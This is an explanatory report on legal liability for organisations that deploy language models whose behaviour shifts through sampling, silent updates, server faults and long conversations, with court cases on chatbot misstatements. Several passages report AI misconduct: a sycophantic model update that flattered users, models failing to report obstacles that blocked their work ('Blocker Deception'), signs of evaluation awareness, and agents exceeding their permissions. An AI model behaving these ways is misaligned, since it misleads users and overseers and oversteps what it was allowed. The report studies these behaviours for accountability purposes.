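# Liability and risk-management duties for organisations that deploy language models with unstable behaviour

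## What do "unstable behaviour", "developer" and "deployer" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. A small number of companies train such models, and many other organisations, from banks to public offices, build services on them. Most of these organisations send each request over the internet to the company that runs the model, through a connection called an API, and pay for the answers. They never hold a copy of the model themselves. The *developer* is the company that trains a model and supplies it to others. The *deployer* is an organisation that uses the model, or a system built on it, in its own work or services.

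A deployer therefore depends on a model that it did not make and only partly controls. Ordinary software mostly behaves the same from day to day unless someone installs a new version, but a hosted language model is less consistent. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, warns that a system can pass inspection one day and behave dangerously the next because of a model update, a change in the documents it searches or a shift in how people use it. If someone is then harmed, the law has to settle who pays, and the deployer has to show what it did to prevent the harm.

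### Three forms of unstable behaviour

*Unstable behaviour* is behaviour that varies between identical requests, over time, or after adaptation, in ways the deployer did not choose or expect. For example, if a shop asks for a friendlier tone and the assistant also stops mentioning the returns policy, the omission is unstable behaviour, but the new tone is not, because the shop asked for it.

Variation between identical requests comes from the way a model writes. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, given the text so far, and the software draws one. Draw again and the sentence may go somewhere else. A setting called temperature governs how much chance enters, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest fragment. Even then repeats can differ, because small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can tip a close choice. *Quantifying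 non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) isolates the effect by sending exact repeats of a prompt to two models, twenty or thirty times over, at temperature 0 and at 0.7. (That title uses "drift" for differences between repeats; the word more often means change over time.)

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency of this kind as separate from average performance. An assistant that answers correctly 95 times in 100 may always fail on the same few questions, or it may occasionally fail on any question. Guarding against errors requires different measures in each case.

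Change over time, or *behavioural drift*, means that a deployed model starts responding differently to the same kind of request, usually because somebody has changed something. Developers sell access to models under two kinds of name. A *snapshot*, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, refers to one fixed version, while an *alias*, such as gpt-4o, refers to whichever version the developer currently assigns to it. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, includes reliance on an alias because the product's behaviour can then change even if nobody has changed its code. Using a snapshot instead is called *version pinning*.

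Pinning a model's version helps, but its answers depend on more than the version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the possible changes by layer. A developer can replace the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or serve them in a more compressed form. It can also leave the weights alone and change the system around them, including the standing instructions, the safety filters and the routing of requests between models. The chatbot and the API can also differ under the same product name. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a *silent update* when it materially affects behaviour and the developer does not publicly disclose it, so an unannounced change to a safety filter can count even if the weights stay the same. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces randomness within one snapshot but does not control which snapshot is in use next month. *Decomposing Yes-No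 Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior" after finding that a pinned model behaved differently in August than in June.

Some drift happens without an update. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the behaviour of agents, which are systems that choose their own steps towards a goal, can shift as their past interactions accumulate.

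Change caused by adaptation starts with the deployer or whoever builds its product. They may rewrite the instructions, attach new documents, or *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. These changes can have unintended effects. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* counted how often models' responses included advice to see a professional or an explicit disclaimer. Gemini 1.5 included one or the other in 77.3% of its responses under one style of prompt and 20.0% under another. GPT-4o did so in 1.3% of its responses under the second style. Those models are old, and the rates will not carry over to current ones. But deployers write prompts, and in that experiment the prompt determined whether most responses included a caution.

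A model with a constant fault, such as giving the same wrong dose for one medicine every time and under every prompt, is dangerous but stable. One way to look for errors is to ask a question repeatedly and measure how much the answers vary. Chaturvedi and colleagues work through a case in which ten answers to a clinical question fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning. The usual measure of variation, entropy, is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers, and here it is about 0.80. Ten identical answers score 0, whether they are all right or all wrong, so repetition can reveal unstable answers but only comparison with a trusted reference can reveal a constant fault.

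Unstable behaviour limits how long a deployer can rely on a test result. A constant fault is already present at launch, so a test that asks the right question would find it. A system with unstable behaviour may answer that question correctly at launch and then change, so that the result no longer holds. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes the same problem for users, who continue to rely on an understanding of the system that may no longer be accurate after an update.

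### The pharmacy's assistant

For example, a hypothetical pharmacy chain offers a chat assistant on its website. The chain's software team built the assistant on a hosted model and wrote standing instructions that tell it to warn about dangerous combinations of medicines. The team's code calls the model by an alias, which moves to newer versions from time to time, according to the documentation from the model's developer. The developer also offers dated snapshots, but it does not know what the chain uses the model for.

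Before launch, the team tested the assistant with several hundred questions, including whether a person on warfarin, a blood thinner, may take ibuprofen. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the assistant gave the warning almost every time. Some months later, the developer points the alias at a new version without publishing a notice. Nobody at the chain changes the code or repeats the tests. The warning now appears in about eight out of ten conversations. A customer on warfarin asks about ibuprofen for a sore back, receives advice on doses but no warning, follows the advice and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

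The case combines drift with variation between identical requests. The update made the warning appear less often, and it was left out at random for some customers. A pharmacist who entered the question once, the morning after the update, would most likely have seen the warning and noticed no problem.

### The supply chain

The pharmacy case has few parties. Many real ones have more, because an *application developer* often stands between developer and deployer: a firm that builds a product on the developer's model and sells it on. Reed and colleagues and Chaturvedi and colleagues both describe how control and knowledge divide along such a chain. Put together, their accounts come to roughly this:

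| Party | Controls | Knows best | Often does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, weights, safety filters, the timing of updates | The model's limits and known ways of failing | How others will use the model |
| Application developer | Instructions, document search, tools, safeguards in the product | How the product fits together | What the developer has changed |
| Deployer | Where the system is used, staff review, the decision to switch it off | Its customers, and what a wrong answer would cost them | Weaknesses found further up the chain |
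| User | The question, and whether to act on the answer | Their own circumstances | That the system has changed |
| Injured third party | Nothing in the chain | The injury | How the output came about |

In the pharmacy case, the user and the victim are the same person, but they can be different people. If the customer had been asking on behalf of an elderly father, the father would be the injured third party, even though he never used the system. The preamble to the EU AI Act, the Union's general statute on artificial intelligence, recognises that a system's use may affect persons other than the deployer (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 13*).

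A hosting company, which runs other firms' models on its own computers, can come between the developer and the deployer, and it also affects how a model behaves. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same model answers differently depending on where a deployer rents it.

No party has all the relevant information, and Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the full burden on any one of them would make it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. This argument has considerable merit, but the parties could close some of the gaps themselves. The developer could ask its customers what they do with the model, and the chain could have rerun its tests. A deployer cannot close other gaps alone. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that none published enough for an outsider to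 verify that the model now in use is the one described in the safety evaluation.

Authors and statutes use the same words for different parties. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the application developer and "user" for the deployer. Under the AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act's "deployer", as defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

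One company can hold several of these roles. A developer that runs a consumer chatbot on its own model is developer, application developer and deployer at once, so it doesn't have to wait for a supplier to tell it what changed. The Act's definition of a "downstream provider", a firm that builds a model into a system, expressly includes firms that use their own model. An operator with more than one role has to meet the duties of each, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 83*. The pharmacy chain is both application developer and deployer. Because it built the assistant and runs it under its own name, it also seems to fit the Act's definition of a provider, although its duties would depend on further legal tests.

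### Four sources of legal responsibility

A contract creates responsibilities that the parties have agreed to take on. The chain has a contract with the developer, and if the developer breaks a promise in it, such as one to give notice of changes, the chain can sue for compensation or perhaps end the agreement. Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, through a court or arbitrator, but English law and many other systems let an outsider enforce a term in some cases, such as when the contract says so. The injured customer has no contract with the developer, and may or may not have one with the chain that covers a free chat assistant.

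English law offers a recent and fairly full account of how contract relates to the other sources. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel that promotes the use of English law for new technology, issued a legal statement in July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only unintended harm. It does not bind courts, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, but few cases on AI liability have reached them. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, contract will generally be the main way to divide liability within the supply chain, and negligence will be the main route where no contract exists.

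*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that the law requires. To win compensation, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. The customer could sue the chain, the developer or both. The case would depend on what each knew and what a careful organisation in its place would have done about an alias that moves.

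*Strict liability* does not depend on proof of carelessness. Here it mainly means liability for defective products, which depends on whether the product was safe enough. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, including software that runs on a supplier's computers, and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Only individuals can claim, for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), for damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and for loss of data not used for professional purposes. The hospitalised customer can therefore claim, but the chain cannot claim for its lost trade. A contract cannot remove the injured person's right to claim. In England, the equivalent statute probably does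 not cover the pharmacy's assistant, because pure software is unlikely to count as "goods" under it, according to Whittaker. The Law Commission plans to review the point. In the United States, product liability is mainly a matter of state law.

Regulatory duties are owed to the public at large, and a public authority enforces them. Under the AI Act, that is usually a national market surveillance authority. These authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious infringements (VdA, *AI Act User Friendly Version*). They can also act against the system itself through withdrawal, which keeps it from being supplied, or recall, which takes a system that deployers already have out of service. Some duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Cooley,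 *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

A breach of regulation does not by itself decide who compensates the victim. If an authority fines the pharmacy chain, the money goes to the state, and the customer still has to bring a claim or reach a settlement. The breach may help that claim, because under the European Union directive a court presumes a product defective once the claimant shows that it fails mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk that materialised. The defendant may rebut this presumption. The customer must also prove the injury and that the defect caused it, though the court presumes causation if the harm is typical of such a defect. If an authority recalls the product, the court takes the recall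 into account but does not presume a defect from it alone.

Complying with regulations does not give general immunity from liability. The directive preserves national claims in contract and negligence, and a product that meets every specific rule can still be defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Compliance is a defence for the manufacturer only if it proves that following a legal requirement caused the defect. This defence is unlikely to cover the assistant that dropped its warning about ibuprofen, because it is hard to think of a rule that would have required the omission.

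## How does a deployed model's behaviour change, and how often?

The pharmacy's assistant began omitting its warning because the developer moved an alias, but the chain's staff would not know that at first. From the API alone, they could not rule out chance, a fault in the developer's servers, a new safety filter, or a conversation so long that the software had discarded its beginning. Different parties control these causes, so anyone asking who could have prevented the injury has to know how each cause works.

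### Chance and rounding

The model computes a score for each possible next fragment of text, or *token*, and the software draws the next token using probabilities derived from these scores. The usual formula, given in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), sets the probability of token *i* to e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*), where *zᵢ* is the token's score and *T* is the temperature. A small *T* widens the gaps between scores, so the leading token gets nearly all the probability. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score instead.

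Suppose the pharmacy assistant's answer depends on a choice between two tokens, one that starts the warning and one that skips it and gives the dose. If the warning token's score is higher by 4.6, the software picks it 99 times in 100 at a temperature of 1. An update that cuts the difference to 1.4 reduces that to 80 times in 100. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the higher score, so the same update would have no effect, but a somewhat larger one that put the warning token's score below the other's would remove the warning from every conversation at once. Real answers involve many such choices, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

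Rounding differences still arise at temperature 0 because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A server processes requests from many customers together in batches. The batch size depends on traffic and can change the order in which numbers are added, so one customer's answer can depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service. Successive requests may also go to different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the returned probabilities fluctuated around a steady average.

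These disturbances are tiny and usually have no visible effect. But if one changes the model's choice between two almost equally likely words early in an answer, the rest may differ too, because the model continues from the text it has already produced. Engineers can write the arithmetic so that batch size makes no difference, as researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab have proposed, but that decision belongs to whoever runs the servers, not to a customer such as a pharmacy that rents the model.

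### New weights under an old name

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind that name in nineteen months, or roughly one every two months. DeepSeek published notes on them, so these were not silent updates, but customers using the alias got each new model whether or not they read the notes.

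Retraining can also change behaviour that the developer meant to leave alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case in unusual detail. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in just under a year. For such updates, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April 2025 update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

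OpenAI tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce the update.

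OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had seen that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT's users had the old model, the new one, the new one under different instructions, and the old one again. Anyone who tested the product on Friday and investigated a complaint the following Wednesday would have examined two different systems.

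OpenAI published mixed results when it launched two more recent models in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that they scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report for the release, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

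The upgrade might be worse for an office that relies on the model to report when it could not find a document, although an organisation that looked only at the overall result would conclude that it was neutral or slightly better. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. A deployer that builds its own product on the API would probably have to write and test similar instructions itself.

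*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation. If a model behaves differently when its text shows such signs, its test results are a weaker guide to how it will behave for customers.

### Changes around the model

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic accidentally changed what customers received from its Claude models in three overlapping ways, while the models' weights stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in detail.

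The earliest fault was in routing. From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer documents, and the answers were worse. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it balanced traffic between servers, which misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

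On 25 August a misconfiguration corrupted token selection on some servers, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word or code might have an obvious syntax error. An attempted repair exposed the remaining fault. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that its software sometimes discarded the most probable token when the temperature was 0, because two parts of the calculation worked at different precision and ranked different tokens first. Engineers had added a workaround. In late August 2025 they replaced it with what they believed was a proper fix, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

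The faults were in the servers, not the model version, so pinning a snapshot would not have protected customers from them. Exposure also depended on the platform customers used to reach the model. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect either platform.

A fault that affects a small percentage of requests can still reach many users. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If 1% of messages were misrouted independently, a person who sent 36 would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual errors were clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the earlier request, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none. A deployer's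 staff could therefore have tried the service and found it normal while other users were getting bad answers.

Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like normal user feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month.

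Developers can also change a deployed model's behaviour by editing its instructions. In *Log Probability Tracking*, Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached the version of the Grok chatbot on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Deliberate, well-tested edits can also go wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April 2026. It told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines removed, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the line on 20 April.

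Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code performs before it answers, because long waits made the program look frozen. A notice in the product explained the change, and users could reverse it with a setting, but most did not. After complaints that the tool had become less intelligent, Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. The notice did not prevent the complaints, since a default applies to everyone who does not change it.

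These changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. A firm whose programmers used Claude Code would therefore have noticed a decline that did not affect firms calling the same models through their own software.

Compression is harder to observe. A host can store a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and can change its answers. Of seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the precision it uses for each model. It serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4. Another host, Groq, offers the same weights without stating the precision, so a customer who moves from one to the other cannot tell from the name whether the model will compute in the same way. (An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run.)

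### Long conversations

A language model keeps no separate memory of a conversation. At each turn, the software sends it the text so far and the new message, and the model computes its answer from both. Every earlier message therefore slightly changes the probabilities of the possible answers. A test of single questions covers only the first turn, and the model may follow its standing instructions less closely in its fortieth answer than in its first.

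A model can also take in only a limited amount of text. When a conversation approaches that limit, the software has to drop or summarise part of it, usually the oldest part. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a classification of failures in AI systems, lists the filling of this limited space as a form of model drift. In the pharmacy, a customer might mention warfarin in the first message, talk about other things for half an hour and then ask about ibuprofen. If the software has discarded the first message by then, the model cannot connect the two medicines, even if it would identify the interaction when given both names. This can happen even when the weights, prompt and version are the same as when the model was tested.

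Claude Code had a fault of this type in the spring of 2026. The program normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that later steps can draw on it. To make resuming sessions cheaper, Anthropic changed the program to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every later turn. The model kept working but lost the record of why it had made its choices, and users complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. A deployer that trims conversations in its own software could introduce the same kind of fault, even if its supplier changes nothing.

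### Agents that exceed their permissions

An agent pursuing a goal may take steps that go beyond what the user allowed. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, call this authorisation drift. Despite the name, they measure overreach within a single task, not change over months. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to write a follow-up email and supplies the contact details it needs. The agent writes the email, but it also looks through private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox. No attacker has told it to do this, and it does so only because the extra material looks useful for the task.

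The researchers built 648 tasks in seven fields, including finance, security and office work. Each task could be completed within the agent's permissions but also offered a tempting shortcut outside them. They tested 13 models over a total of 25,207 runs. They counted a run as overreach if the agent made a call that matched one on a prepared list of forbidden calls, and a separate language model judged whether the agent had completed the task.

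The models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks and overstepped in 57% of its runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3%, but it completed just 27% of the tasks, and an agent that does less has fewer chances to overstep. Overstepping was usually unnecessary, since for 86% of the tasks analysed at least one run finished the work without breaking a limit. Agents most often overstepped by collecting too much data, which tended to happen early in a run. Later in a run, they more often widened the task or kept working after it was finished.

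For a deployer, how consistently a behaviour recurs matters at least as much as its overall rate. When Cao and colleagues ran every task four times, each model's overall rate of overreach hardly changed. For the three models with the highest rates, a task that produced overreach once produced it in about 83% to 86% of runs. That is closer to a constant fault than to random variation, so a test before launch could well have found it. Weaker models were less consistent.

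The percentages do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents and kept a task only if it tempted the agent in at least two of eight trial runs by two models. This selection may have contributed to one of those two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, having the highest rate of all thirteen. A human reviewer who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route workable in 70% of them, so some of the overreach may reflect badly built tasks. The method can also undercount violations, because it misses any that nobody had put on the list.

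When the researchers made the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B agent plan first and then carry out its plan, overreach fell from 61% of runs to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within the limits, the share that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%.

### How often hosted models change

The best-known early measurement dates from 2023 and is now mostly of historical interest. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that the share of its programming answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) mistakenly cites this as a change that happened without a new version. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, the study explicitly compared two versions.

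The main objection to the figure is that it largely reflected formatting. The June version tended to wrap its code in markup, which is not valid code, and the test ran each answer exactly as it arrived. The model had not lost most of its ability to program. But a business whose software passed the answers straight to another program would still have had a broken product, and newer models also vary in their formatting. In a small trial by Chishti and colleagues across several Claude models, database and login code stayed stable, while output was more erratic on tasks that required a strict data format.

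Chauvin and colleagues have since measured changes in services whose names stayed the same. They watched 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular supplier, for more than four months in 2025. Every hour they sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities of the leading candidates. They then compared each series of 24 readings with the 24 before it, using the average distance between the two:

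*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*āᵢ*⁽¹⁾ − *āᵢ*⁽²⁾|

Here *n* is the number of tokens observed, and *āᵢ*⁽¹⁾ and *āᵢ*⁽²⁾ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two series. Averaging smooths out the hour-to-hour noise from batching and leaves any lasting shift. The researchers flagged a change only if *S* exceeded 1 and was also at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent mean. An *S* of 1 means that the tokens' probabilities typically moved by a factor of about 2.7. Monitoring an endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

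They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Added together, the periods of observation come to 42.8 years, so the average is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. A deployer that depends on one such endpoint might expect a large shift about once a year, but the average conceals wide differences between suppliers:

| Supplier | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Combined years of observation | Endpoints |
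|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Three others | 0.3 | 1 | 3.0 | 13 |

Open-weight models account for 34 of the 37 changes. The weights of such a model are public and fixed, but a host can still compress them, replace its software or move to other chips. Open-weight models also made up most of the sample, so they would have had most of the changes even at equal rates. Azure, xAI and OpenAI together had about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year, based on only three events, while the other suppliers, which mainly host open-weight models, had about 1.1. OpenAI had no changes in 6.9 years of observation, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because that result would not be surprising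 even if the true rate were as high as 0.4 a year.

Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 appear to be duplicates, since two models each showed the same change on their free and paid versions.

A detected change need not be harmful, either. In one case the names of the returned tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a cosmetic alteration. Conversely, a new safety filter that acts only on medical questions might not change the response to "x", even though it could matter far more to a pharmacy. The high threshold must also have missed smaller shifts. The method works only where a supplier returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on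 OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, did so. The sample contained none of Anthropic's or Google's own endpoints.

Developers could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing what they change, and the scorecard in Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* (August 2026) measures how far they do. It asks 29 questions about each of nine developers, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The average score was 44% of the maximum, and OpenAI had the most points, with 23 out of 37. These are some of the individual results:

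| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Offer versioned or dated names | 9 of 9 |
| Keep public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Document snapshots that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| List which snapshot each alias currently uses | 2 of 9 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Let an outsider match the served model to its safety tests | 0 of 9 |

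Release notes are common, but they cover new models and prices better than changes to existing models. Only three or four of the nine developers document behaviour changes in versions already on sale (the scorecard's text and tally differ on the number). None of the seven that run both an API and a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses. A pharmacist who tries a question in the public chatbot may therefore be testing a different model from the one the pharmacy's assistant uses.

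Most developers publish substantial safety test results, so the zero in the last row of the table does not mean that they skip testing. However, those results are hard to connect to the deployed service. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 identifies the tested models only by family, while the API offers dated snapshots, so an outsider cannot tell which snapshot produced the figures. Anthropic came closest to making the connection, because it names a fixed version and states that it ran its evaluations on the final release, but a customer still has to trust that the API serves that version. The obstacle does not seem to be technical. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so a customer who records the code can check later that nothing in the deployment has changed.

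One person scored all nine developers, and a co-author checked the evidence but did not rescore them, so individual points are open to dispute. The scorecard measures disclosure rather than stability, so a score doesn't show how often a developer changes its models.

Deployers do not reliably notice failures themselves. Bajaj examined 36 publicly documented incidents and found that existing monitoring had raised no alarm in 53% of them. The true share may well be higher, because the incidents come from court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts, which would not include failures that nobody noticed. Bajaj's cases of silent failure are not limited to language models and include the accounting software behind the UK Post Office's wrongful prosecutions.

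A difference in a model's output may be due to chance rather than a change by the developer. In a trial by Chishti and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and one that failed a security test the next. They took this as a sign that the developer had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, through a website that gave no fixed version number, and chance could have produced the same result.

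Contracts can make it harder to gather better evidence. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either expressly or through broader clauses against competing uses. Cohere, which had the second-highest transparency score, expressly forbids access for benchmarking. A pharmacy that checks its own assistant for missing warnings is unlikely to count as a competitor, but the broader clauses could lead to disputes over larger comparisons of different developers' models.

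## When is a deployer liable for harm its model causes?

Few courts have ruled on harm from language models, and the clearest early rulings concern false statements. A false statement is easier to judge than a missing warning because a court can compare the text with the facts. In either kind of case, the deployer is likely to argue first that the software produced the words and nobody at the company chose them.

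### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the site, where the rule was that nobody could claim after travelling. Moffatt paid full fares of C$794.98 out and C$845.38 back, and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada did not pay, although one of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

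British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

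Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone misleading information that they reasonably rely on and suffer a loss as a result. The damages were C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Business Law Today points out that the tribunal's ruling was not a court decision, and it binds only the two parties. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so nobody established whether the chatbot would have given the next customer the same answer. Rivers's finding that the airline had been careless takes up one paragraph and relies mainly on the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page. The decision is good evidence that a deployer cannot disclaim responsibility for its chatbot, but much weaker evidence of how much care would have been enough, because Air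 Canada did not try to show that it had taken any.

### Google's AI Overviews

On 20 January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an AI-generated summary. It began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and subscription traps. The system had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. Six days later, the same search produced a new text with different accusations, including unexpected invoices for "premium gold packages" after phone calls.

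The publisher and a company it owns asked for an interim injunction, and on 28 May the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted most of it. The injunction bars Google from repeating the listed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The falsehood was ordinary, as Vetrugno observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (2026), but the legal reasoning was new. German courts had treated search engines as intermediaries that need to act only once someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, because the system had worded and structured them itself and had added claims that none of the linked pages contained.

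Google replied that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court rejected this, because a person who makes a statement is not normally excused just because others could disprove it with further research. It compared the summaries to newspaper headlines, for which a publisher is liable even though readers could read the full article. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

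Google also argued that there was no danger of repetition because, by the time of the hearing, the same search no longer produced the disputed text. The court accepted that the summaries vary, but Google had not given a binding promise to stop, and nobody could be sure that the algorithms would not produce the claims again. Similarly, a deployer that responds to a complaint by repeating the customer's question and getting a good answer has not shown that the problem is over.

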